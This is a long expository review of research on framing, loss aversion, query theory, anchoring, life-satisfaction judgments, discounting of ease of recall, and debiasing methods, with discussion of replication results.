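One of his examples is a gamble with a 50 percent chance of winning $150 and a 50 percent chance of losing $100. Few people accept it, and most want the possible win to be at least twice the possible loss. He then describes the same gamble in terms of wealth, asking people to estimate their total wealth, W, and choose between having W for certain and equal chances of having W − $100 or W + $150. Now they mildly prefer the gamble, and the sums seem trivial.

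In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and give losses more weight. If a lost dollar counts twice as much as a gained one, the first gamble feels worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −25, so people refuse it although they would gain $25 on average.

The same rule predicts a different choice when every outcome is $100 lower. People must either lose $100 for certain or take equal chances of winning $50 and losing $200. The certain loss counts as −200 and the gamble as 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 2 × 200 = −175, so the gamble is less bad, and most people take it. Yet hardly anyone thinks being $100 richer or poorer overall should affect such a choice.

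In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the original prospect theory choices with 4,098 people in 19 countries and found most of the same patterns, though often weaker. There is much less evidence for the wealth version. Kahneman calls his experiments on it informal and says nobody had studied such choices systematically.

### Saving 200 or losing 400

A framing effect occurs when two descriptions of the same options lead to different choices. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, from 1981, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One program will save 200 of them. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read this version, 72 percent chose the certain option. Others read that 400 people would die under the first program, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance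 that 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain option.

Kahneman compares the two versions to his two pictures of blocks, since each makes some features easy to see and hides others. People find saving lives for certain especially attractive and letting people die for certain especially repellent. They accept whichever description they are given without translating it into the other.

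The effect has replicated well, at roughly half its original size. In *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, Kühberger (2023) estimates it at about 0.6 standard deviations, equivalent to a rise from 36 to 64 percent. Results from 36 research teams in 2014 and from more than 100,000 people in 49 countries are consistent with that estimate. In a 2022 project, Michael DeKay and colleagues varied the numbers, the wording and what was at stake (human lives, money, animals or crops), and found an average gap of about 26 percentage points.

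One exception is *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025). Gaines asked 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020 how their state should loosen its pandemic rules, and found a gap of only about 5 points, which could be due to chance. People may think harder about a real danger. But the gap was about 20 points among the 134 people who knew someone who had died of COVID, a group too small for a firm conclusion. Most other pandemic replications that Gaines collected found effects at least as large as the one from 2014.

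If the effect arises because each version leaves out part of the outcome, stating the whole outcome should remove it. In 2001, James Druckman told people that under the certain option "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and they no longer clearly favoured either program. This fits the accessibility account, but Kühberger points out that it isn't clear whether the second verb or the second number made the difference.

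"200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400. A reader could take it to mean at least 200, which would make the program better than one under which 400 die. David Mandel reported in 2014 that the framing effect disappeared when he wrote "exactly 200", but Christina Chick and colleagues found in 2016 that it persisted even with such clarifications. Misreading may explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

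### The order of thoughts

Owning something also changes the price people put on it. In one experiment, researchers gave mugs to a random half of the participants and let everyone trade. Kahneman reports that people made about half as many trades as they would have if ownership had no effect on value. The usual explanation for this endowment effect is that sellers see giving up the mug as a loss, and people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

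Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed another explanation in 2007, which they called query theory. It has four steps:

1. People break the question of what a mug is worth into smaller questions, such as what is good about having it and what is good about having the money instead.
2. They put these questions to memory one at a time. Owners begin with the reasons for keeping the mug, and people without one begin with the reasons for taking the money.
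3. The answers to the first question interfere with recall for the second, so the second yields fewer.
4. The price reflects the balance of what they recalled.

For example, suppose an owner and a non-owner both know the same five good reasons on each side. Each person recalls four reasons when answering the first question but only two when answering the second. The owner then has four reasons in mind to keep the mug and two to sell it, and the non-owner has the reverse.

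Johnson and colleagues compared sellers, who owned a mug, with choosers, who could take either a mug or cash. Sellers usually set a price at least twice as high as choosers do. When asked to list their thoughts, the two groups listed different thoughts in a different order, and these differences predicted their prices. The gap disappeared when the researchers told sellers to start with the reasons for taking the money and choosers to start with the reasons for having the mug. In another experiment, the order of the questions produced a similar gap among people who didn't own the object.

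A fixed dislike of losses can't easily explain this result, because the sellers still had a mug to lose. But the result doesn't prove that memories were blocked. People may give more weight to the first reasons they write down, or guess which side the experimenter wants them to favour. The theory also relies on memory, so it makes no direct prediction when people have all the relevant facts in front of them, such as when they price a gamble from a written description.

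Experience can also reduce the endowment effect. John List found that seasoned traders of sports cards were less reluctant to exchange what they owned, including mugs. In 2005, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found no gap between buying and selling prices for mugs after giving people anonymity and practice with the pricing procedure. Query theory could explain both results if practice teaches people to consider reasons both for and against trading, but neither study measured which reasons people thought of.

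Query theory may also apply to the disease problem. In a 2020 study, Daniel Wall and colleagues asked people to list their thoughts as they chose. Those who read about lives saved listed arguments for the certain program earlier and more often than those who read about deaths.

Defaults, the options people get if they do nothing, are another possible case. In a natural experiment Kahneman describes, Pennsylvania drivers had a full right to sue after a car accident unless they gave it up for a lower insurance premium, and 79 percent kept it. In New Jersey, the limited right was the default, and only 30 percent paid for the full right. Drivers may have considered the default first and so thought of more reasons for it. But they may also have kept it to avoid paperwork, or because they took it as a recommendation.

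A similar idea about what comes to mind has weaker support. In 1993, Eldar Shafir described two parents in a custody dispute, one average in every respect and one with striking strengths and weaknesses. Most people chose the second parent when asked whom to award custody, but most also chose that parent when asked whom to deny it. Shafir proposed that people look for strengths when choosing and weaknesses when rejecting. A large replication project in 2018 didn't find this pattern, and its result went slightly in the opposite direction. Researchers therefore need to measure which considerations a question brings to mind, not just offer a plausible story about them.

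### Anchors

Anchoring occurs even when people know that the number they have just considered is irrelevant. Chapman and Johnson describe a demonstration in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, decided whether Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe before or after the resulting year, and then guessed the actual year. People whose last three digits were higher guessed later years.

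Tversky and Kahneman originally explained anchoring by proposing that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), proposed that anchors work through memory. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, people consider whether it could be 3,000 miles long and look for evidence that fits, such as how far the United States extends from north to south. That evidence is still accessible when they estimate the river's length. If the anchor is 200 miles, they may think only of the river's course through Louisiana. The theory is called selective accessibility because considering the anchor makes only some of the evidence accessible.

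Strack and Mussweiler tested this with 32 students. Some decided whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, and others whether it was taller or shorter than 25 metres. Similar questions were about the gate's width or the size of Cologne Cathedral. When the students then estimated the same dimension, estimates after the high and low anchors differed by 1.75 standard deviations. When they estimated a different dimension of the same building, the difference was only 0.24. A number alone should have influenced both estimates equally, but evidence about a building's height is of little use for judging its width.

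In a second study, also with 32 students, some questions paired two very different things. For instance, students compared the winter temperature in the Antarctic with −20°C or −50°C and then estimated the temperature in Hawaii. This time, the lower anchor led to higher estimates, presumably because the students used the Antarctic as a contrast.

These two studies had only eight people per condition. The third was larger, with 67 students, but raises a problem for the theory. It included absurd anchors, such as a length of 45,000 kilometres for the river Elbe. People rejected these quickly and then took longer to give their own estimates, which suggests they hadn't yet thought of relevant evidence. Yet absurd anchors influenced estimates at least as much as plausible ones. Strack and Mussweiler suggest that after rejecting an absurd anchor, people consider the most extreme value that is still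 possible. If so, the original comparison isn't the only source of the bias.

The adjustment theory has problems too. In an experiment that Chapman and Johnson describe, Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman chose high anchors that only 15 percent of an earlier group's estimates had exceeded. When they asked new participants whether the true value was above the anchor, far more than 15 percent said yes. The anchor had influenced these participants before they had any estimate to adjust.

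Other researchers suspect that people take the anchor as a hint, or that the anchor changes how they use the scale. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed the second explanation. In their view, someone who has just thought about a raccoon's weight will feel that 1,000 pounds is an enormous number and so give a lower estimate for a giraffe, even if they picture the giraffe as being just as big as they otherwise would.

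Chapman and Johnson tested the memory account of anchoring on judgments of value as well as fact. Asking people to think of ways the item differed from the anchor reduced the anchoring effect. Asking for similarities changed nothing, as we would expect if people already think of them unprompted.

In *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, people compared New York's average yearly temperature with a very high number. They then gave higher estimates of winter temperatures, but not of summer temperatures. The theory explains this, since the high number brings to mind hot days, which people judging summer would have thought of anyway.

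However, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, found no evidence of selective accessibility in five experiments. Four used a test that should have revealed it, and the fifth used a different method. They also argue that some earlier tests had a weak theoretical basis. The evidence for adjustment is also inconclusive. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people move in one direction away from an anchor, while *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* argues for a mixture of the two processes. Anchoring is among the most reliable effects in this field, but researchers still disagree about its cause.

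The effect is less dependable when people say what they would pay. In a 2003 experiment, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had American students treat the last two digits of their social security number as a price and say whether they would pay it for various products. The students then stated the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered about $56 on average, compared with about $16 for the fifth with the lowest.

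Later experiments gave mixed results. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues found only very weak effects in 2012, and in 2020 Konstantinos Ioannidis and colleagues found none when people priced a bottle of wine after seeing an obviously random number. Sangsuk Yoon and colleagues found the effect in new experiments in 2019, and concluded that differences in procedure don't explain why others had failed to find it. A 2021 meta-analysis of 53 studies by Lunzheng Li and colleagues found a moderate average effect, apparently smaller than in the early, influential experiments. An arbitrary number can therefore influence how much people offer, but it probably seldom triples the offer.

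### Judging a whole life

People asked about their life as a whole have many things they could consider. In 1988, Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The correlation between the answers was negligible when the happiness question came first, but 0.66 when the dating question did. Kahneman regards this as attribute substitution, with students reporting the feeling that the dating question has just stirred up. A 1991 study by Schwarz and colleagues found that the correlation between marital satisfaction and life satisfaction rose similarly, from 0.32 to 0.67, when the marriage question came first.

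Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi challenged this conclusion in 2005. They combined the existing experiments on question order, added new ones, and found that the order usually made only a small difference. People's answers depended mostly on concerns that come to mind whenever they think about their lives.

Temporary accessibility corresponds to recent use in the activation formula, and lasting accessibility to frequent use. A survey question makes a thought accessible for a few minutes, but people in a troubled marriage think about it every day, so a question about it should add little. That could explain why question order matters less for important parts of life than for last month's dates. It doesn't explain the large effect for marriage in 1991, which a small study may have overestimated.

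Repeated surveys offer another way to estimate how much passing thoughts affect answers. If an answer is the sum of a lasting part and a temporary part that is unrelated from one occasion to the next, the correlation between two surveys equals the lasting part's share of the variation. If passing thoughts accounted for three quarters of the variation, the correlation would be only 0.25. In 2008, Alan Krueger and David Schkade found a correlation of 0.59 between life satisfaction ratings given two weeks apart. The remaining 41 percent includes careless answers and other random error, so passing thoughts probably account for less than that. But identical questionnaires may bring the same thoughts to mind both times, which would make a temporary influence look like a lasting one.

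Passing thoughts may matter more when people judge a life they don't lead. In 1998, Schkade and Kahneman surveyed nearly 2,000 students in the Midwest and Southern California. Students in the two regions were equally satisfied with their lives. But those asked to predict how satisfied a student like themselves would be expected higher satisfaction in California, largely because of the climate and cultural opportunities. Schkade and Kahneman called this a focusing illusion. People think of sunshine when asked about California, but those who live there mostly think about other things.

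The comparison could miss a real difference, because Californians might be happier but rate themselves against other Californians. Still, the small effects of question order don't count against this result, because people have many lasting concerns to draw on when they judge their own lives but little beyond the obvious differences when they imagine living somewhere else.

### Is there a true value?

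When an anchor changes someone's estimate of a river's length, researchers can check the estimate against the actual length. There is no such figure for what a mug is worth to someone, so it is harder to say that an accessible thought has distorted its value.

One possible test is consistency. People who see both versions of the disease problem nearly always agree that they should make the same choice in both, but that doesn't settle which choice to make. Kahneman describes how the economist Thomas Schelling asked students whether a tax allowance for children should be larger for rich families than for poor ones. The idea outraged them. Schelling then pointed out that the tax table could take a family with two children as its standard case and charge childless couples extra. The students thought poor couples should pay a smaller surcharge than rich ones, but that is the same thing as giving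 the poor a smaller allowance for children. A tax table has to use one description or the other, and people's intuitions don't reveal an underlying preference that holds for both.

Kühberger doubts that framing effects show irrationality, and argues that they reflect mental processes that are usually adaptive. A speaker who calls a glass half empty may also be telling the listener that it used to be full. This defence is weaker when an experimenter picks the description at random, though participants usually don't know this.

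We can also judge a valuation by people's later experience. By this standard, a price was too high if the buyer regrets paying it. Kahneman suggests that experienced traders have learned to go by long-term value instead of the momentary pain of giving something up. But he doesn't think the long term should always take priority. He imagines one investor whose wealth has fallen from 4 million to 3 million and another whose wealth has risen from 1 million to 1.1 million. The first has more reason to be satisfied with their finances, but the second is happier today. A theory of value that ignored such feelings would leave out part of what people care about.

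In *What Daniel Kahneman thought about economics*, Starmer and Sugden (2025) respond to Kahneman's view that behavioural economists were still too attached to the rational agent. They say that many economists use the mathematics of maximising utility only to represent considerations that a reasonable person might have. A dislike of losses could be one of these, in which case a seller who asks more for a mug than they would have paid for it isn't necessarily making a mistake.

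In the keyboard experiment, students' offers depended on arbitrary digits, but students with high and low numbers alike offered more for the cordless keyboard than for a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues called this "coherent arbitrariness". The students seem to have had a real preference between the products without knowing how many dollars either was worth to them.

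## When people discount or override the first thought

A thought that comes to mind easily doesn't always decide the judgment. Suppose the resident's sister is a divorce lawyer. The resident can immediately think of a dozen divorces but knows why, and so may give them less weight when estimating the town's divorce rate. Psychologists call this discounting. The surer someone is of one cause of an event, the less reason they see to believe in another. The resident may also remember a rule, such as that quiet marriages are easy to forget, and use it to correct or replace the first impression.

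### Why famous surnames seem rare

Daniel Oppenheimer's *Spontaneous Discounting of Availability in Frequency Judgment Tasks* (2004) reports three experiments on discounting. In the first, people judged famous surnames to be rarer than comparable surnames, although relying on availability alone should have made the famous ones seem especially common. In the second, people underestimated how common their own surnames were. The third used people's initials in a letter-frequency task, and reminding people of another possible reason the letters came to mind easily was enough to make them discount that ease. Oppenheimer concludes that people can discount ease spontaneously, even when nobody tells them about the other cause.

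These people must have over-corrected for ease, not simply ignored it. Suppose two surnames are equally common, and meeting people with each name gives it 5 points of ease. One name also belongs to a president, which adds another 5. Someone who goes by ease will think the president's name is more common, by 10 points to 5. Someone who ignores ease has no reason to favour either name, and someone who removes exactly the effect of fame will judge the two equal. The president's name will seem rarer only if the person subtracts too much, for instance by attributing all 10 points to fame while still counting the other name's 5. *You think your first name is rarer than other people do* (Jarrett, 2012) describes Oppenheimer's explanation as over-compensation.

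People may underestimate how common their own surnames are for a different reason. Jarrett describes a study by John Kulig in which 247 students rated their own first names as rarer than other students rated the same names. Students with rarer names also tended to be happier with them, so Kulig attributes the effect to a wish to be different. That wish can't explain the result for famous surnames, but people may believe that celebrities tend to have unusual names, which would produce the same result without any discounting.

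In the 1973 study of famous names, fame had the opposite effect and made a group seem larger. A later experiment with Canadian students confirmed this, with an effect of 0.78 standard deviations. The difference may come from the question, because someone judging how common the name "Nixon" is can easily see why it sounds familiar, while someone judging whether a list contained more men or women isn't thinking about any one name and is less likely to think of fame as an explanation. Pachur cites Oppenheimer's work in suggesting that people consider where their memories come from, as they seem to do with murders in the news.

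### Discounting in time

*The availability heuristic revisited* reports an experiment in which students gave the lowest frequency estimates when they believed that something irrelevant had helped them recall examples, and the highest when they believed it had hindered them. That is what discounting predicts, but only 28 students took part.

Menon and Raghubir (2003), in *Ease-of-Retrieval as an Automatic Input in Judgments*, tested whether people can still discount difficulty in recalling something after they have felt it. Students read an advertisement that listed ten features of an unfamiliar computer and then recalled either two or eight of them. In the first experiment, with 133 students, those who recalled two features were more willing to recommend the computer than those who recalled eight (4.33 against 3.27 on a 7-point scale).

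In a later experiment, some students were told that other people had found the recall task difficult. Those who heard this before the task were more willing to buy or recommend the computer after recalling eight good features (5.95) than after recalling two (4.35). They could blame the task for the difficulty, and apparently judged by the number of good features instead. Students who heard it after the task were again more willing after recalling two features (5.61) than eight (4.78). In the final experiment, even hearing it beforehand did not have this effect when a television quiz show was on while the students worked. Menon and Raghubir conclude that people use felt ease automatically but need attention to discount it.

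The evidence for this conclusion comes from small groups, with about 13 students per condition in the timing experiment. It also depends on the few-versus-many task, which has often failed to produce the expected effect in larger samples. In one of the original assertiveness experiments, telling students that others had found the task difficult made no reliable difference.

### When a rule comes to mind

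Kahneman argues that in an error of intuition, a person both forms a misleading impression and fails to correct it. In his example, distant mountains look blurred, so people use blur to judge distance and make predictable mistakes on hazy days. They know the day is hazy and could allow for it, but they usually don't.

The students who judged Tom W. could have adjusted their rankings for the sizes of the fields. Those who judged Linda could have noticed that one description included the other, which settles the question regardless of their first impression. The students were quite capable of both thoughts, but few had them. Kahneman thinks this is because the easier answer feels right and nothing prompts people to look for a rule.

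On this account, a rule also has to be accessible for people to use it. Richard Nisbett, David Krantz and colleagues gave people problems with the same statistical structure but different subjects. People reasoned statistically most often about games of chance, sometimes about sports, and rarely about the psychology of individuals. They also did so more often when the wording mentioned sampling. In a 1988 experiment by Gigerenzer and colleagues, people gave more weight to the proportions of engineers and lawyers when they drew the descriptions from an urn themselves. Henry Zukier and Albert Pepitone found in 1984 that people also used such proportions more when told to think like statisticians than when told to think like psychologists.

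Kahneman cites evidence that correction is also harder when people are under time pressure, doing a second task, in a good mood, or working at the wrong time of day for them, such as "morning people" in the evening or evening people in the morning. In a 1988 experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, people watched silent films of a woman who looked anxious. Some were told that she was discussing embarrassing topics, which would make most people nervous, and others that the topics were bland. Observers with nothing else to do took the topics into account when they judged whether she was an anxious person in general. Those who also had to memorise the topics mostly did not, even though the topics were the information they needed to correct their judgment.

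Statistical training helps if the problem contains a cue to use it. The graduate students who ranked fields of study for Tom W. had learned statistics, but they still judged by similarity. In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman tried a version of the Linda problem that placed the two critical descriptions side by side. About 85 percent of undergraduates made the error, compared with 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Franca Agnoli and Krantz found that even brief training in the logic of sets improved answers to a simple version.

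Some evidence supports Kahneman's expectation that people correct a first impression too little. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich asked people when George Washington became president. People who didn't know tended to start from 1776, the year of American independence, and adjust from there. Their average answer was about 1780, nine years too early.

But the people who judged famous surnames corrected too much, so people don't always correct too little. This may be because someone who starts from 1776 can stop at the first year that sounds plausible, whereas someone who attributes a name's familiarity to fame may dismiss that familiarity entirely. Neither can tell how large the correction should be.

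### Seeing one version or both

Many biases appear only in between-person designs, in which each participant sees one version of a problem and researchers compare groups. In a within-person design, each participant sees every version. Kahneman prefers between-person designs for studying intuition because seeing every version draws people's attention to a factor they might not have considered on their own. For example, someone who puts a price on rescuing 2,000 birds and then 200,000 will realise that the number is supposed to matter.

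Judging two options together (joint evaluation) can have the same effect, as it did with the dinnerware, but only if the comparison brings a relevant rule to mind. People in the cold-water experiment had been through both trials, and most still chose to repeat the longer one. In the letter study, Tversky and Kahneman found the same bias towards the first position whether one person compared the two positions or different people judged each. People can't learn how common K is in either position just from seeing both mentioned.

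Between-person designs can mislead too. In 1999, Michael Birnbaum asked one group to rate how large the number 9 is on a scale from 1 to 10, and another group to rate 221. The average rating was higher for 9 (5.1 against 3.1), presumably because people compared 9 with other small numbers and 221 with other three-digit numbers. Nobody thinks 9 is larger than 221, so a difference between groups needn't mean that anyone holds an inconsistent belief. This objection is serious for ratings of pain or importance. It is weaker for the dinnerware study, since a dollar is worth the same to both groups, and it doesn't apply to the Tom W. study, in which each student ranked all nine fields.

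Which result is typical depends on whether the situation lets people compare options. A patient who hears one description of an operation is much like someone in a between-person experiment, while an employer with two applications can compare them. A bias that disappears on comparison may therefore be common in everyday life, even though people would accept the rule they are breaking if someone pointed it out. In 2008, Stanovich and West found that many biases, including framing effects and neglect of base rates, had little or no relation to cognitive ability when each person saw only one version. This fits Kahneman's account, since intelligent people may need a reminder of the rule as much as anyone else.

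### What helps, and by how much

Paying people for correct answers made no difference in the letter study. Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues (2007), in *Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight*, cite a 1999 review by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth, who found no replicated case in which higher stakes removed a departure from rational choice. Payment doesn't help people who don't know a better method, because they only put more effort into the wrong one.

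Most experiments that paid people for correct answers offered small sums. In a 2023 study of 1,236 students in Nairobi, Benjamin Enke and colleagues let some earn more than a month's income. These students took about 40 percent longer to answer, but they did only slightly better or no better on anchoring problems, base-rate problems and puzzles like the bat and ball. This is evidence against the view that people make such errors because they are sensibly saving effort.

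Another common piece of advice is to consider the opposite, which means asking why your first judgment might be wrong. In 2004, Lawrence Sanna and Norbert Schwarz tested this with students who had an exam coming up. Students asked four weeks before the exam expected to finish studying 4.4 days early, while others asked five minutes before it said they had finished only 0.3 days early. Students who first listed three reasons why they might fail made more realistic predictions, but those who listed 12 did not. In a 2006 study by Kathryn Kadous and colleagues, professional market analysts made less optimistic forecasts after thinking of two ways a company's plan could fail, but not after trying to think of 12.

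Schwarz and colleagues explain that people who struggle to find 12 reasons they might fail infer that failure is unlikely, so the advice to list such reasons may not help those who follow it most diligently. The doubts about the few-versus-many task also apply to this explanation. The benefit of listing two or three reasons doesn't depend on it, since the content of those reasons could be enough to help.

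Considering the opposite can also make people overcorrect. The day before the American presidential election of 2000, participants predicted that Al Gore would win the popular vote by about 5 percentage points. He won it by 0.3 points but lost the presidency. Afterwards, people who were only asked to recall their predictions remembered a lead of 0.6 points. This is an example of hindsight bias, the tendency to believe that one expected what happened. A second group first listed 12 ways in which Gore could have won, and also remembered a lead of 0.6. A third group listed 12 ways and was then told that the task was extremely difficult and perhaps possible only for people with a good knowledge of politics, which gave them another explanation for their difficulty. They no longer showed hindsight bias, but remembered predicting a lead of 7.5 points when they had actually predicted 4.7.

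Some researchers have tried to make people think harder by using print that is difficult to read. Hyunjin Song and Schwarz asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Of the 17 who read the question in a clear font, 15 answered "two", overlooking that it was Noah, compared with 8 of the 15 who read it in a difficult font. Another well-known experiment tested whether difficult fonts help people solve puzzles like the bat and ball. But when Andrew Meyer and colleagues combined its results with those of 16 attempts to repeat it, in 2015, they found no effect on how many people solved the puzzles.

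Listing alternatives brought estimates of natural deaths closer to the truth, but a list of unlikely diseases made disease as a whole seem less likely. Supplying base rates often isn't enough either, as the study of engineers and lawyers showed. Restating the problem in whole numbers helps more, though most people still get it wrong. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 women have breast cancer, that 8 of these 10 test positive, and that 95 of the 990 without cancer also test positive. A woman who tests positive then has an 8/(8 + 95), or about 8 percent, chance of having cancer. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that about 24 percent of people solved such problems when they saw counts, compared with 4 percent when they saw probabilities.

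Training has produced some of the more encouraging results. Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that a single session with a computer game reduced several biases, including anchoring and reliance on representativeness, by at least 32 percent. An instructional video reduced them by at least 19 percent. Two months or more later, the reductions were still at least 24 percent for the game and 19 percent for the video. The training didn't cover judgments of frequency based on ease of recall.

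A test of bias can remind people of their training, so in 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues used a business case that students didn't know was connected with the training. Among 290 students, those who had already been trained were 29 percent less likely to choose the inferior solution, which fitted their initial hypothesis. The course timetable, not random assignment, determined who trained first, so other differences between the groups might have contributed to the result.

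After an explanation, the correct answer can even become a person's first thought. In 2021, Esther Boissin and colleagues explained the bat-and-ball problem to people who had got it wrong, then gave them similar problems with very little time to answer. Many then gave the right answer immediately, and the benefit lasted for at least two months. These puzzles can all be solved the same way, but the resident would find it harder to practise a rule for estimating the divorce rate, because the right correction depends on which couples they know and why those couples came to mind.
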